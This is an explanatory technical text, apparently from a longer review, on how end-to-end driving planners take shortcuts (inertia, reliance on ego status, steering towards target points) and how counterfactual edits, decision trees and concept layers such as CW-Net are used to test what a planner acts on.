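Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the copying model's failure in CARLA, a realistic simulator. They trained a network on recordings of a software expert, with the front camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command as inputs. A stationary car in the recordings nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the network learned to associate zero speed with no acceleration. The researchers call this the inertia problem, and counted a case whenever the car had stood still with no throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

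They expected more training data to help, but in the hardest conditions it made things worse:

| Test condition | Success, 10 h of data | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New town and weather, empty roads | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 57% | 43% | 6% | 28% |
| New town, familiar weather, empty roads | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |

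Waiting at red lights is unlikely to explain the 42%, since the same model drove through 78% of the red lights it met in that condition. The bottom row shows that the harm was not universal. Chance in training also matters, as two networks that differed only in their random seed failed differently, one by crashing and the other by stopping too often. However, a separate comparison with four training runs for each amount of data also found that inertia increased with more data.

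Codevilla and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. This requires it to extract visual cues such as a clear road or a green light, which it can then use for driving. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but hardly changed in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

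*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) goes further by training a first stage to predict whether the car should stop or go. Timeouts almost disappeared on the same benchmark, but a few cars still stalled at traffic lights. The study observes that nearby movement, such as a change in the distance to the vehicle ahead, can prompt a stalled car to start. A car at the front of the queue does not get this prompt.

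Another approach is to change the data. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) selected frames by whether the correct output had changed since the previous frames, which made the dataset smaller without losing important information. In the 100-frame example, this method would select the five frames that the copying model gets wrong.

Planners still got stuck in 2026, and getting stuck could raise their comfort score on a popular benchmark. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark based on CARLA. The score divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts the comfortable ones, so a car keeps collecting comfortable seconds while it stands still. Across eight models, the correlation between the score and time spent stationary was 0.97. When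 they scored comfort per metre driven instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

### Planning from ego status

On an easy benchmark, the vehicle's speed can be nearly the only input that matters to a planner. Ego-MLP, the camera-free network that matched the best open-loop scores, comes from *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by Li, Yu and colleagues (2023). It receives speed, acceleration, yaw angle and the driving command. Li and colleagues compared it on nuScenes with versions of the end-to-end planners UniAD and VAD that also receive ego status. The table gives averages over the three-second plan.

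| Planner | Distance from the recorded path | Collisions | Plans that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP does worse than other models on the road-edge measure, which Li and colleagues introduced because staying on the road requires knowing something about where it is. They attribute much of Ego-MLP's success on the other measures to the nuScenes dataset, since the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of it.

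In the most informative test, VAD received blank camera images. It could no longer detect any objects, but its average error rose by only 9 centimetres. The collision rate rose by more than half, so the cameras still mattered in some scenes.

Li and colleagues also changed the speed input and left the images alone. When they halved the speed, VAD's error rose to 3.19 metres, which they take as a sign that VAD depends too much on ego status. This is weaker evidence, because they measured the error from the path of a car at its original speed, and a car moving at half that speed should end up somewhere else.

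*Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts how benchmark designers responded. The first version of NAVSIM left out scenes that a car could handle by holding its velocity, and did not score plans by their distance from the recorded path. An ego-only network was then no longer competitive with planners that used sensors. Dependence on the vehicle's own motion is still a research problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tests for it on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and proposes an architecture that processes the scene separately from the vehicle's motion.

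Removing ego status altogether may be the wrong fix. *DriveMLP* (2026) tests planners with and without it on the nuPlan benchmark. Adding ego status lowered the score of a transformer trained by imitation from 61.3 to 54.8. It raised the score of a simpler network trained by reinforcement learning in closed loop from 78.8 to 90.4, but the same network lost about a point when trained by imitation. *DriveMLP* suggests that models trained by imitation learn false correlations from the vehicle's motion, whereas models trained in closed loop learn how motion and decisions interact. That fits the copying example, since a model that never pulls away would earn little reward in closed loop.

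### Steering towards the target point

Route guidance can also become a shortcut. In CARLA, many planners receive target points that mark the route, placed in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why planners trained by imitation recovered so well from small steering errors, which ought to accumulate. They trained one version of the planner TransFuser with target points and another with plain commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its route on average and never strayed from it, while the version with commands completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

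To find out why, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then bent towards the nearest target point, whatever the road looked like. This brings the car back to the centre of the lane if the point is close, but makes it cut the corner if the point lies beyond a bend. Two planners drove into the opposite lane this way. TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate at that moment, but its planned path did not follow the map.

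They suspected the step that averages image features over the whole scene, which discards information about where things are. When they replaced it with a component that keeps positions, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras, which show the model how to recover, reduced collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. In later CARLA work on the guidance signal, *LEAD* (2025) studies what happens when the expert drives with information the learner lacks, and aligns the two, including in how they receive the route.

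Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found the same shortcut outside the model, in Bench2Drive's standard controller, which sometimes steers towards the target point instead of following the planned path. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When they disabled this behaviour on a ten-route subset, UniAD completed no route successfully and its driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's score stayed at about 52. A dummy with no sensors that drove towards the target points at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6 under the standard controller.

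Ten routes is a small sample, but a drop of that size is hard to explain by chance. The result also affects other research, because Wang, Jiang and their co-authors used Bench2Drive's driving score as the closed-loop standard for judging open-loop measures. The controller may account for part of the score of some models they compared.

### Removing an object from the scene

An engineer can change a speed or a target point by editing a number. To find out whether a planner responds to a pedestrian, she needs a counterfactual, a second version of the scene without the pedestrian but otherwise identical. In a simulator, she can delete the pedestrian and render the scene again. This edit is exact, but the planner may behave differently on real images.

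Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, edited real images to test six published planners. They located each pedestrian from the dataset's 3D annotations, traced the outline with a segmentation model and filled the gap with a second model that paints in a plausible background. For a planner with lidar, they also deleted the points that fell on the pedestrian. They then ran the planner on both versions and measured the average distance between the two plans:

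$$F = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \lVert X^{\text{with}}_t - X^{\text{without}}_t \rVert$$

Here $X_t$ is the planned position at time $t$, over 2.5 seconds. They computed the same distance for a second edit that darkened and tinted the image to resemble night. They compared the two edits in 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. Removing the pedestrian changed the plan more than the night edit did in only 4–23% of these scenes, depending on the planner.

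Yang, Huang and colleagues also checked whether the plans moved in a safer direction. They selected the 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. Making the pedestrian visible both shifted the plan by half a metre and increased the clearance by half a metre in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). The plans from SimLingo, a planner trained in simulation, moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. The researchers also scored how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a separate set of scenes from nuScenes, the best planner scored 0.10 and the recorded human drivers scored 0.57.

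These are open-loop results over a short horizon, so a planner might still brake later, as the pedestrian gets closer. But they suggest that planners can do well on a benchmark partly because they drive cautiously in general. DiffusionDrive, for example, planned to cover only half the distance that the human drivers covered.

Newer image generators also accept written instructions, which makes it easy to add things as well as remove them. *SparseWAM* (2026) uses the generator FLUX.2 to remove the car in front, insert a pedestrian, or change the scene to night or rain, with 400 pairs of images for each edit. Researchers use similar edits to test what the features of a sparse autoencoder respond to. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that the driving model names in its written reasoning.

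### Searching for the smallest change

Removing an object tests a cause that someone already suspects. A counterfactual search instead looks for the smallest change to the scene that flips the decision, and so can reveal a cause that nobody thought of. It uses a generative model $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a realistic image. Starting from the code $z_0$ of the real scene, the search looks for

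$$z^* = \arg\min_z \Big[ L\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z_0) \Big]$$

Here $f$ is the planner and $y'$ is the decision the engineer wants to reach, such as "drive on" instead of "stop". The decision loss $L$ is high while the planner's decision is unchanged. The distance penalty $d$ grows as the scene departs from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The search uses the gradient of this total to adjust the code in small steps, generating a new image after each step, until the decision flips.

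In the junction example, the light is red and a car is waiting ahead. Let the decision loss be 1 if the planner stops and 0 if it drives on, and let $\lambda$ be 0.2. The distances are invented, and a real loss would change gradually so that the search has a slope to follow. As before, the faulty planner stops only for stationary cars, and the sound one stops for red lights too.

| Change to the scene | Distance | Total for the sound planner | Total for the faulty planner |
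|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turn the light green | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Move the waiting car away | 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Both | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the sound planner, the search changes both the light and the car. For the faulty planner, it moves only the car, and the new image shows a vehicle driving on towards a red light. If $\lambda$ were 0.3, the penalty for changing both would be 1.2, and the search would leave the sound planner's scene unchanged. An engineer whose search returns an unchanged scene should therefore lower $\lambda$ before concluding that nothing would change the decision.

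STEEX and OCTET are methods of this kind for driving scenes. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe STEEX as using a pre-trained generative model to change a scene's style while keeping its structure. It can therefore change how things look, perhaps the colour of a light or the wetness of the road, but not where they are. At the junction, it could not move the waiting car, so it could not distinguish the faulty planner from the sound one.

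OCTET removes this restriction. It represents the scene as separate objects, and its search can adjust their positions as well. It could therefore find that moving the waiting car is enough. The drawback is that the search can also move objects to places where they would never be.

Without the generator, a search over raw pixels could flip the decision by adding a faint pattern of noise, from which the engineer would learn nothing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are images with small, meaningless changes that make a network give the wrong answer. The distance penalty doesn't prevent such changes. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) notes that methods that only limit the distance ignore how likely the result is, so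 the nearest scene that flips the decision may be one that never occurs.

### Letting the changed scene play out

An edited image shows how the plan changes at one moment. To see what happens next, the engineer needs a simulator that can run the changed scene forward. HUGSIM rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D so that the car can leave the recorded route and still receive matching camera images. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues object that its score is still based on the planned path rather than the path the car drives.

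Other simulators use a world model, a generative model that has learned how traffic scenes develop over time. *CounterScene* (2026) uses one to change how another driver behaves. In one recorded scene, a car joining from a side road gives way. *CounterScene* identifies this yielding as what keeps the scene safe, then gradually shrinks the gap the car leaves until it cuts in and the test vehicle has to brake hard. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) changes scenes from written instructions and filters out behaviour that makes no sense. When its developers gave it 30 unreasonable instructions, such as telling a car to turn where there was no junction, the filter caught the vast majority.

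These tools are good for finding dangerous situations but less suited to identifying a cause. Only the planner's first response gives a clean comparison, because after a few seconds the other road users have reacted to the change, the test vehicle has reacted to them, and the two versions of the scene differ in many ways.

### When an edited scene misleads

Some edits fail. *SparseWAM* lists cases in which the generator left part of the object visible, altered other road users or the road layout, or added visible artefacts. Human reviewers rejected 1.82% of its edits. Yang, Huang and colleagues checked their edits with an independent detector instead, which found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the images after removal. They also painted similar patches on empty road to check whether the patches themselves affected the planners. These patches had 5–17% of the effect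 of removing a pedestrian.

A realistic edit can still change several things at once. If an engineer removes the waiting car at the junction, she also removes its brake lights and shadow, and reveals the stop line behind it. If the planner then drives on, any of these changes could be the reason. Other inputs may still carry traces of the car. If the planner takes several frames or cameras, the car will remain in the images she didn't edit, and ego status will still show the vehicle slowing down. Yang, Huang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by keeping only scenes in which the pedestrian appeared in no other camera. The image-editing pipeline in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) is designed to hold the vehicle's past motion and route intent fixed, which isolates the effect of the image but can make the inputs contradict each other.

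Contradictory inputs are one way an edit can take the planner outside its training data. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to 100 m/s, it planned an absurd path, but that is weak evidence of how it behaves at real speeds. Yang, Huang and colleagues' main result has a milder version of this problem. In most of their scenes the recorded car was standing still, so they reran them with the speed input set to 4 or 8 m/s. Without those runs, only 53 cases needed a reaction, and the planner avoided the pedestrian in one of them. That rate matches the 1.9% in the main result, but one success is too few to confirm it.

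An unnatural edit is more likely to cause a spurious change in a model's output than to hide a real one. If a planner swerves after an edit, it may be reacting to an artefact. VAD's plan, however, hardly moved on average when every camera went blank, so the strangeness of blank images is only a weak objection to concluding that VAD relied little on its cameras.

### What a paired test adds to an attribution

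In a paired test, the engineer runs the same planner twice, with one difference between the inputs. Once she has ruled out random sampling, any difference between the outputs must come from that change. An attribution map can't establish this by itself, because it scores parts of one scene and doesn't show what the planner would have done in another. A paired test also shows the direction of the effect. An attribution map may give a pedestrian's pixels high scores whether the planner steers towards or away from the pedestrian, and Yang, Huang and colleagues found planners doing both.

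The result applies only to that scene and that change. As with occlusion, one cause can mask another, so the engineer should test all four combinations of light and car. A planner that responds to both will proceed only when the light is green and the car is gone.

A paired test also can't show whether the planner should rely on the features it uses. Yang, Huang and colleagues assume that darkening the image should not change the plan, but many people would want a car to slow down at night. Someone has to decide on the right response before a result can count as a pass or a failure.

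The number of scenes a test needs depends on the question. In Yang, Huang and colleagues' data, the result for lighting stopped changing within 14 frames, and the result for how far a planner tends to drive stopped changing within 51 frames. Establishing whether a planner responds to danger took hundreds, because few recorded scenes contain a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise hit.

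## Planners built to show what they act on

Engineers use heat maps and edited scenes when there is little else in a planner to examine. Some developers try to avoid needing these methods by building planners with readable parts, such as a list of detected objects or a layer of named concepts. A readable part explains a decision only if the planner uses it, and uses it in the way its label suggests.

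### Detected objects, forecasts and occupancy maps

UniAD, one of the planners that Yang, Liu and their co-authors explained with attribution, is an end-to-end model built from modules whose outputs an engineer can draw as boxes, lines and shaded areas. It merges its camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid of features, then runs the modules, ending with the planner. One module detects and tracks road users, another finds lanes and road edges, and a third forecasts where each road user will go. A fourth predicts occupancy, meaning which patches of ground something will occupy over the next few seconds.

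UniAD's modules pass activations to one another, and the displayed boxes are a separate translation of those activations. The planner works mostly from the activations rather than the boxes. It starts with those that represent the vehicle itself, adds the route command and draws other information from the grid. It can therefore use information that no box shows and ignore a box that is on the screen. The displayed occupancy map affects the path more directly, because in a final step at run time UniAD adjusts the planned path to keep away from ground that the map marks as occupied.

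In the experiments on shortcuts, the plans did not always depend on what the planners displayed. VAD's average error rose only slightly when blank images left it with no detected objects, and TransFuser drew a quite accurate road map but planned a path that did not follow it.

An engineer can test whether the plan depends on an intermediate output by editing that output instead of the image. In UniAD, she could delete the activations that represent the waiting car and run the planner again. If the plan changes, the planner was using those activations. If it doesn't, the planner may still have used information about the car from the grid. To rule that out, she would have to erase the car from the grid as well, and editing the image may be easier.

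A cost map is more closely tied to the decision. It gives each patch of road a number for how undesirable it is to drive there, and the planner picks the proposed trajectory with the lowest total. Suppose that driving on at the junction crosses patches that cost 1, 1 and 8, for a total of 10, while stopping has a total cost of 4. The planner stops because of the 8. If the engineer changes it to a 1, the total for driving on falls to 3 and the planner drives on.

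The cost map faithfully explains why the planner chose one trajectory over another, but not why the network assigned a cost of 8. The reason may be the waiting car, the red light, or the fact that drivers in the training data usually stopped at that spot. The engineer's question is now more precise, but she still needs a paired test to answer it.

### Policies small enough to read

A decision tree avoids this problem if it is small enough for a person to read from beginning to end. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the scene, and the answers lead to an action. A tree for the junction might have two questions:

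1. Is the light red? If so, stop at the line or behind the car ahead, whichever comes first.
2. If not, is there a stationary vehicle within 15 metres? If so, stop behind it. Otherwise, hold the current speed.

The tree for the faulty planner, which stops only for stationary cars, would lack the first question, and an engineer would see the fault by reading the tree. She could also find every branch that ends in "hold the current speed" and check that none can be reached when the light is red. This check covers every scene the tree could receive, which road tests of a neural network cannot do.

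Developers can fit such trees to data. In imitation learning, the usual procedure tries many questions and keeps the one that best separates the scenes in which the driver braked from those in which he didn't. It then repeats this within each group. In reinforcement learning, developers can start with a soft tree, whose questions have graded answers such as "70% yes". Training can then adjust the questions in small steps, much as it adjusts a neural network. Afterward, the developers round every answer to yes or no to make the tree readable. Rounding changes the policy, so they need to test the tree after rounding.

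Small trees can produce worse driving because their actions are coarse. Suppose the second branch always brakes at 1.4 m/s². From 20 km/h, the vehicle stops in about 11 metres, 2 metres short of a car standing 13 metres ahead. From 25 km/h, it needs about 17 metres and hits the car. More conditions on speed and distance would help, but a tree with ten conditions in a row can have up to 1,024 endings, too many to read carefully.

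A developer can also end a branch with a short formula instead of a fixed action. With speed $v$ and distance $d$ to the car ahead, the constant deceleration that stops the vehicle 2 metres short is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d-2)}$$

This gives 1.4 m/s² from 20 km/h and 2.2 m/s² from 25 km/h, and the tree stays small. But decisions that don't reduce to a short formula, such as judging whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross, still need a larger tree or a cruder rule.

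A more serious limitation is that a decision tree is readable only if its inputs are. A tree can test whether a light is red because another model has already identified the light and its colour in the camera image. A tree that worked on raw pixels might test whether pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.3, which would mean nothing to a reader. Decision trees are therefore best suited to the planning stage of a modular system or to narrow tasks such as keeping a safe gap. They also inherit the perception system's errors. If that system reports a red light as green, the car will run the light even though an engineer can follow every step of the tree's decision.

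### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck keeps the large network but makes its decisions pass through a small layer of units with names. One part of the model, $g$, turns the input $x$ into a list of concept scores, and a second part, $f$, computes the output from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Developers train $g$ on examples in which people or software have marked each concept as present or absent. The concepts therefore have names before training, whereas researchers who use a sparse autoencoder have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Since $f$ receives only the concept scores and not the input, an engineer can change one score by hand, run $f$ again and see how the output changes.

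*Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, 2024) is an early driving version that uses a concept layer to predict control commands from sequences of driving scenes. The model performed competitively with one that used ordinary, unlabelled visual features. Echterhoff also proposes using the concepts to interpret changes in behaviour. If a driver starts to leave a larger gap, the concepts may indicate whether something on the road prompted the change or the driver's preference has shifted.

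### How CW-Net wraps an existing planner

The concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, adds a concept layer to a working planner. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, built it and tested it in a real car. The design first appeared in a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the paper in September 2026, with different human studies.

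The original planner doesn't take camera images. Its input is a symbolic description of the scene from the perception system, with road users, the map and the route. It chooses a trajectory in four steps:

1. A scene encoder $H$ turns the description into a set of activations $h$.
2. A trajectory generator $G$ proposes $k$ candidate trajectories, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_k$.
3. A second encoder $E$ combines the scene with each candidate to produce activations $z_i$, one set per candidate.
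4. A reward layer $R$ turns each $z_i$ into a number $r_i$ for how closely the candidate resembles human driving, and the planner selects the highest.

Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour instead of requiring developers to specify one.

To make CW-Net, they froze $H$, $G$ and $E$ so that further training could not alter them. They then removed the reward layer and put two new parts in its place. The concept classifier $C$ turns $z_i$ into scores $c_i$ for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer $R'$ computes the reward from these scores. The planner selects the trajectory

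$$\hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{\imath}}, \qquad \hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{i \in 1,\dots,k} r'_i, \qquad r'_i = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big)$$

Two training signals shape the new parts. The first is a set of labels for the type of scenario, which teaches the classifier to assign one named concept to each unit. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers used 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The second signal is the trajectory that the original planner chose. If $b$ is the number of that trajectory, the usual form of this loss, cross-entropy, is

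$$L_{\text{drive}} = -\log \frac{e^{r'_b}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{r'_i}}$$

The loss is low when the new planner gives the original planner's choice a much higher reward than the alternatives, so CW-Net learns to copy the original planner's decisions, including its bad ones.

Suppose the junction scene involves only two concepts, and that the new reward layer multiplies the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" by 3 and subtracts twice the probability of "close to another vehicle".

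| Trajectory proposal | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the waiting car | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Drive on | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Move into the empty lane | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.4 |

The planner stops. The loss is 0.25 if the original planner also stopped. If the original planner drove on, the loss is 1.95, so training would change the classifier or the reward layer to favour driving on.

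CW-Net's dashboard shows the concept scores of the selected trajectory as percentages, which here would be 90% for approaching a stopped vehicle and 40% for being close to another vehicle. Stopping beat driving on by 1.7, of which the first concept contributed 0.9 and the second 0.8. The second mattered almost as much because its score was much higher for the rejected trajectory. The dashboard doesn't show that score, so a driver would probably conclude that the car stopped because it was approaching a stopped vehicle. An engineer who wants to know why the planner chose a trajectory also needs the scores of the others and the weights in the reward layer.

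### Driving ability and concept accuracy

Kenny and colleagues ran both planners in closed-loop simulations on the nuPlan benchmark. The original was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at setting off from a stop. Adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1%. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and senior author of the paper, repeats this figure in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), but describes it as a comparison with top driving algorithms. In the preprint, it compares the same planner with and without CW-Net, so it measures how much the concept layer affects driving performance.

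The concepts themselves were much less accurate. The preprint reports an average precision of 23% and recall of 77% on driving data held out from training. If 100 of 1,000 scenes contained a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with those figures would flag 77 of them, but it would also flag about 258 scenes without one, so more than three in four of its detections would be false.

Some of those errors may come from the labels. The preprint describes its labels as multinomial, which normally means one type per scene. If a car is close to a cyclist while approaching a stopped vehicle, and the dataset records only one of these, a model that correctly identifies the other is marked wrong. Training on several labels per scene, as MIT News describes, should reduce this problem. However, The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports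 that the published paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

### Three tests on a private track

Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, and an engineer and a researcher rode along. The dashboard showed the detected objects on a map, the planned trajectory and the concept percentages. Tomov says the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so its mistakes don't represent Motional's current system.

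In the first test, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off area. The driver thought the area was the reason, but the display showed a high probability of "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually drove the car further from them and engaged self-driving again. The probability fell and the car drove off.

The result fits the parked-car explanation, but moving the test vehicle also changed its position relative to everything else. Removing the parked cars and leaving the test vehicle in place would have been a cleaner test. According to a footnote in the preprint, this test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner's own reward layer, so the concept scores didn't determine the trajectory. The explanation was therefore post hoc, and the main argument for CW-Net's faithfulness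 doesn't apply to it.

The second test had a better comparison. At another location, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept probability. After the team aligned the recordings in time, the runs with and without the cone differed by 1.12 and 1.6 on these measures, while random events differed by more than 200 on average.

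Removing the cone showed that it wasn't necessary for the stop, but not that the stopped-vehicle unit was responsible, because the other concept units fed the same reward layer. The obvious next test is to hold that unit at a low value for every trajectory, recompute the rewards and see whether the planner still chooses to stop. This requires no driving, since the reward layer is small and its inputs are on record. In the preprint's favour, the unit also strongly predicted braking across the tests, and the car tended to slow down when the unit's probability rose above 50%.

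The cyclist test is the most important for safety. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, even though the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. An observer who saw only the car's behavior would have concluded that the planner was working. During the tests, the driver noticed the low probability and began to engage self-driving from lower speeds.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit him. The car's built-in rule-based safety systems overruled the planner and stopped the car. This is the most dangerous form of the problem with intermediate outputs, in which they include a detected object that the planner does not use.

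The cyclist case also qualifies one of the claims made for CW-Net. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", but in this case the car braked and no concept had triggered it. CW-Net explains which trajectory the planner selected. If another system overrides that trajectory, an explanation of the car's movement has to include the override. Here, the most useful message the dashboard could have displayed was "emergency braking active".

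The cyclist reading could also have been low without any fault in the planner, either because the planner responded to cyclists through another unit or because the classifier missed the cyclist. The preprint's average recall of 77% implies that such misses are common. The driver was right to slow down without knowing the cause, but it took the engineers' analysis to find the fault. The preprint is inconsistent about that fault, attributing it to missing inputs in its account of the test but suggesting in its conclusion that there may have been too few cyclists in the training data or that part of the training loss was ineffective. These faults would need different repairs. For example, more recordings of cyclists would not help a planner that never receives cyclists as input.

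The track tests also used only one driver and no comparison group, so they can't show how much the display changed his behaviour. Even without the display, he might have become more cautious after approaching a cyclist several times.

### Can people predict the car better?

The preprint reports an online study of 120 people that tested this question. Participants followed the events of the three track tests from the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanation and the other received a generic one. Both groups then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief, for example that the cone had caused the stop. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. The difference was 1.58 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

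But the study measured whether people gave up a belief, not whether they could predict the car's behavior. A participant who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has a reason to stop blaming the cone, even if the message is false. The researchers also chose three situations in which the driver's first guess was wrong. If the guess had been right and CW-Net had raised a false alarm, believing the display would have misled people. The study therefore shows that the explanations were convincing, but evidence that they were correct has to come from the track tests.

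The published version has two studies that address prediction more directly. The Rundown reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other analysed data from 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a harder comparison than a generic message, because speed and steering also help people predict what a car will do next. Participants predicted behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. MIT News describes the improvement as significant.

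The situations in these studies came from roads in Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person drove the car manually while it collected the public-road recordings for the 99-person study. Tomov writes that the team deployed CW-Net on a test track and on public roads around the city, which could be misread as saying that it drove in traffic. Manual driving was a sensible precaution with a planner that failed to account for cyclists, but it meant that participants saw real streets without the consequences of the planner's own mistakes, so the study is less informative about a car under the planner's control.

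Nobody has established that the explanations prevent crashes. According to The Rundown's summary, the project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept with limited scenarios and one type of planner, and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A developer at a desk has that time, but researchers would need to study supervision to find out whether a safety driver does.

### The case for causal faithfulness

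Kenny and his co-authors call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. Their argument is largely correct, though limited in scope. In the main design, the new reward layer receives only the concept scores, so nothing can influence the choice between trajectories without changing those scores. Kenny told MIT News that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". A language model that writes a reason beside its trajectory has no such guarantee, since the trajectory might have been the same whatever reason it wrote.

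The guarantee covers the planner with CW-Net installed. MIT News says that CW-Net leaves the original deep learning model unaltered. This is true of the frozen encoders, but CW-Net replaces the reward layer, which made the final choice. The original layer could use anything in $z_i$, while the new one can use only what the concept units pass on. An average difference of less than 1% is reassuring about ordinary driving, but the two planners could still choose differently in a few rare scenes. This doesn't matter if a company drives with CW-Net in place, but the company loses the guarantee if it keeps the original planner in control and runs the concepts alongside, as in the parked-vehicle test.

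An explanation can be faithful even when its concept reading is wrong. When the car braked beside the cone, there was no stopped vehicle, but Kenny and colleagues argue that the explanation was still faithful because it identified the planner's mistake. This is a fair use of the term, since engineers want to know what the planner responded to even when it was wrong about the road. But the argument holds only if "approaching stopped vehicle" is a good description of what the unit represents, and the network's architecture can't guarantee that.

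### Concept leakage

A concept unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose CW-Net has no concept for a red light, but the planner it copies stops at red lights. The classifier could learn to give "close to another vehicle" a probability of 84% when the light is green and 81% when it is red. Both probabilities are reasonable when the car is close to another vehicle, but the reward layer could learn to drive on at 84% and stop at 81%.

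The dashboard would read "Close to another vehicle: 81%". The unit with that name caused the stop, but not because the other vehicle was close. If the engineer moved the other vehicle, the car might still stop, with no entry on the display to show why.

Joint training can make the classifier's units more likely to carry information beyond their labels. Kenny and colleagues train the classifier on scenario types and the new reward layer on driving decisions, both at the same time. If the driving loss can also adjust the classifier, training will favour any change that helps to reproduce the original planner's choices, even one unrelated to the labels. Preventing the driving loss from adjusting the classifier would remove this effect, but the units could still carry extra information by accident, because a probability can take many more values than "yes" and "no".

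The selection formula gives a further reason to suspect leakage. A label such as "close to cyclist" mostly describes the scene, which is the same for every candidate trajectory at a given moment. $R'$ gives identical rewards to candidates with identical scores, so the planner can only choose between candidates whose scores differ. For "approaching stopped vehicle", some of that difference is legitimate, since a trajectory that turns off the road no longer approaches the vehicle. But the planner also has to choose between braking gently and braking hard behind the same car, and the scenario labels provide little information about which is better. If CW-Net matches the original planner on such choices, the scores probably contain details about the trajectories that the labels don't describe.

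The low precision in the preprint is further evidence of this. Most positive readings disagreed with the labels, yet the car drove almost exactly as before. The reward layer may be using the scores to separate good trajectories from bad ones, whether or not the scores match the concepts they are named after. A less worrying explanation is that the concepts are meaningful but badly calibrated. Precision depends on the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes", and a classifier with many false positives may still give higher scores to scenes where the concept is present. The reward layer uses the scores themselves, not the yes-or-no answers, so the car could still drive well.

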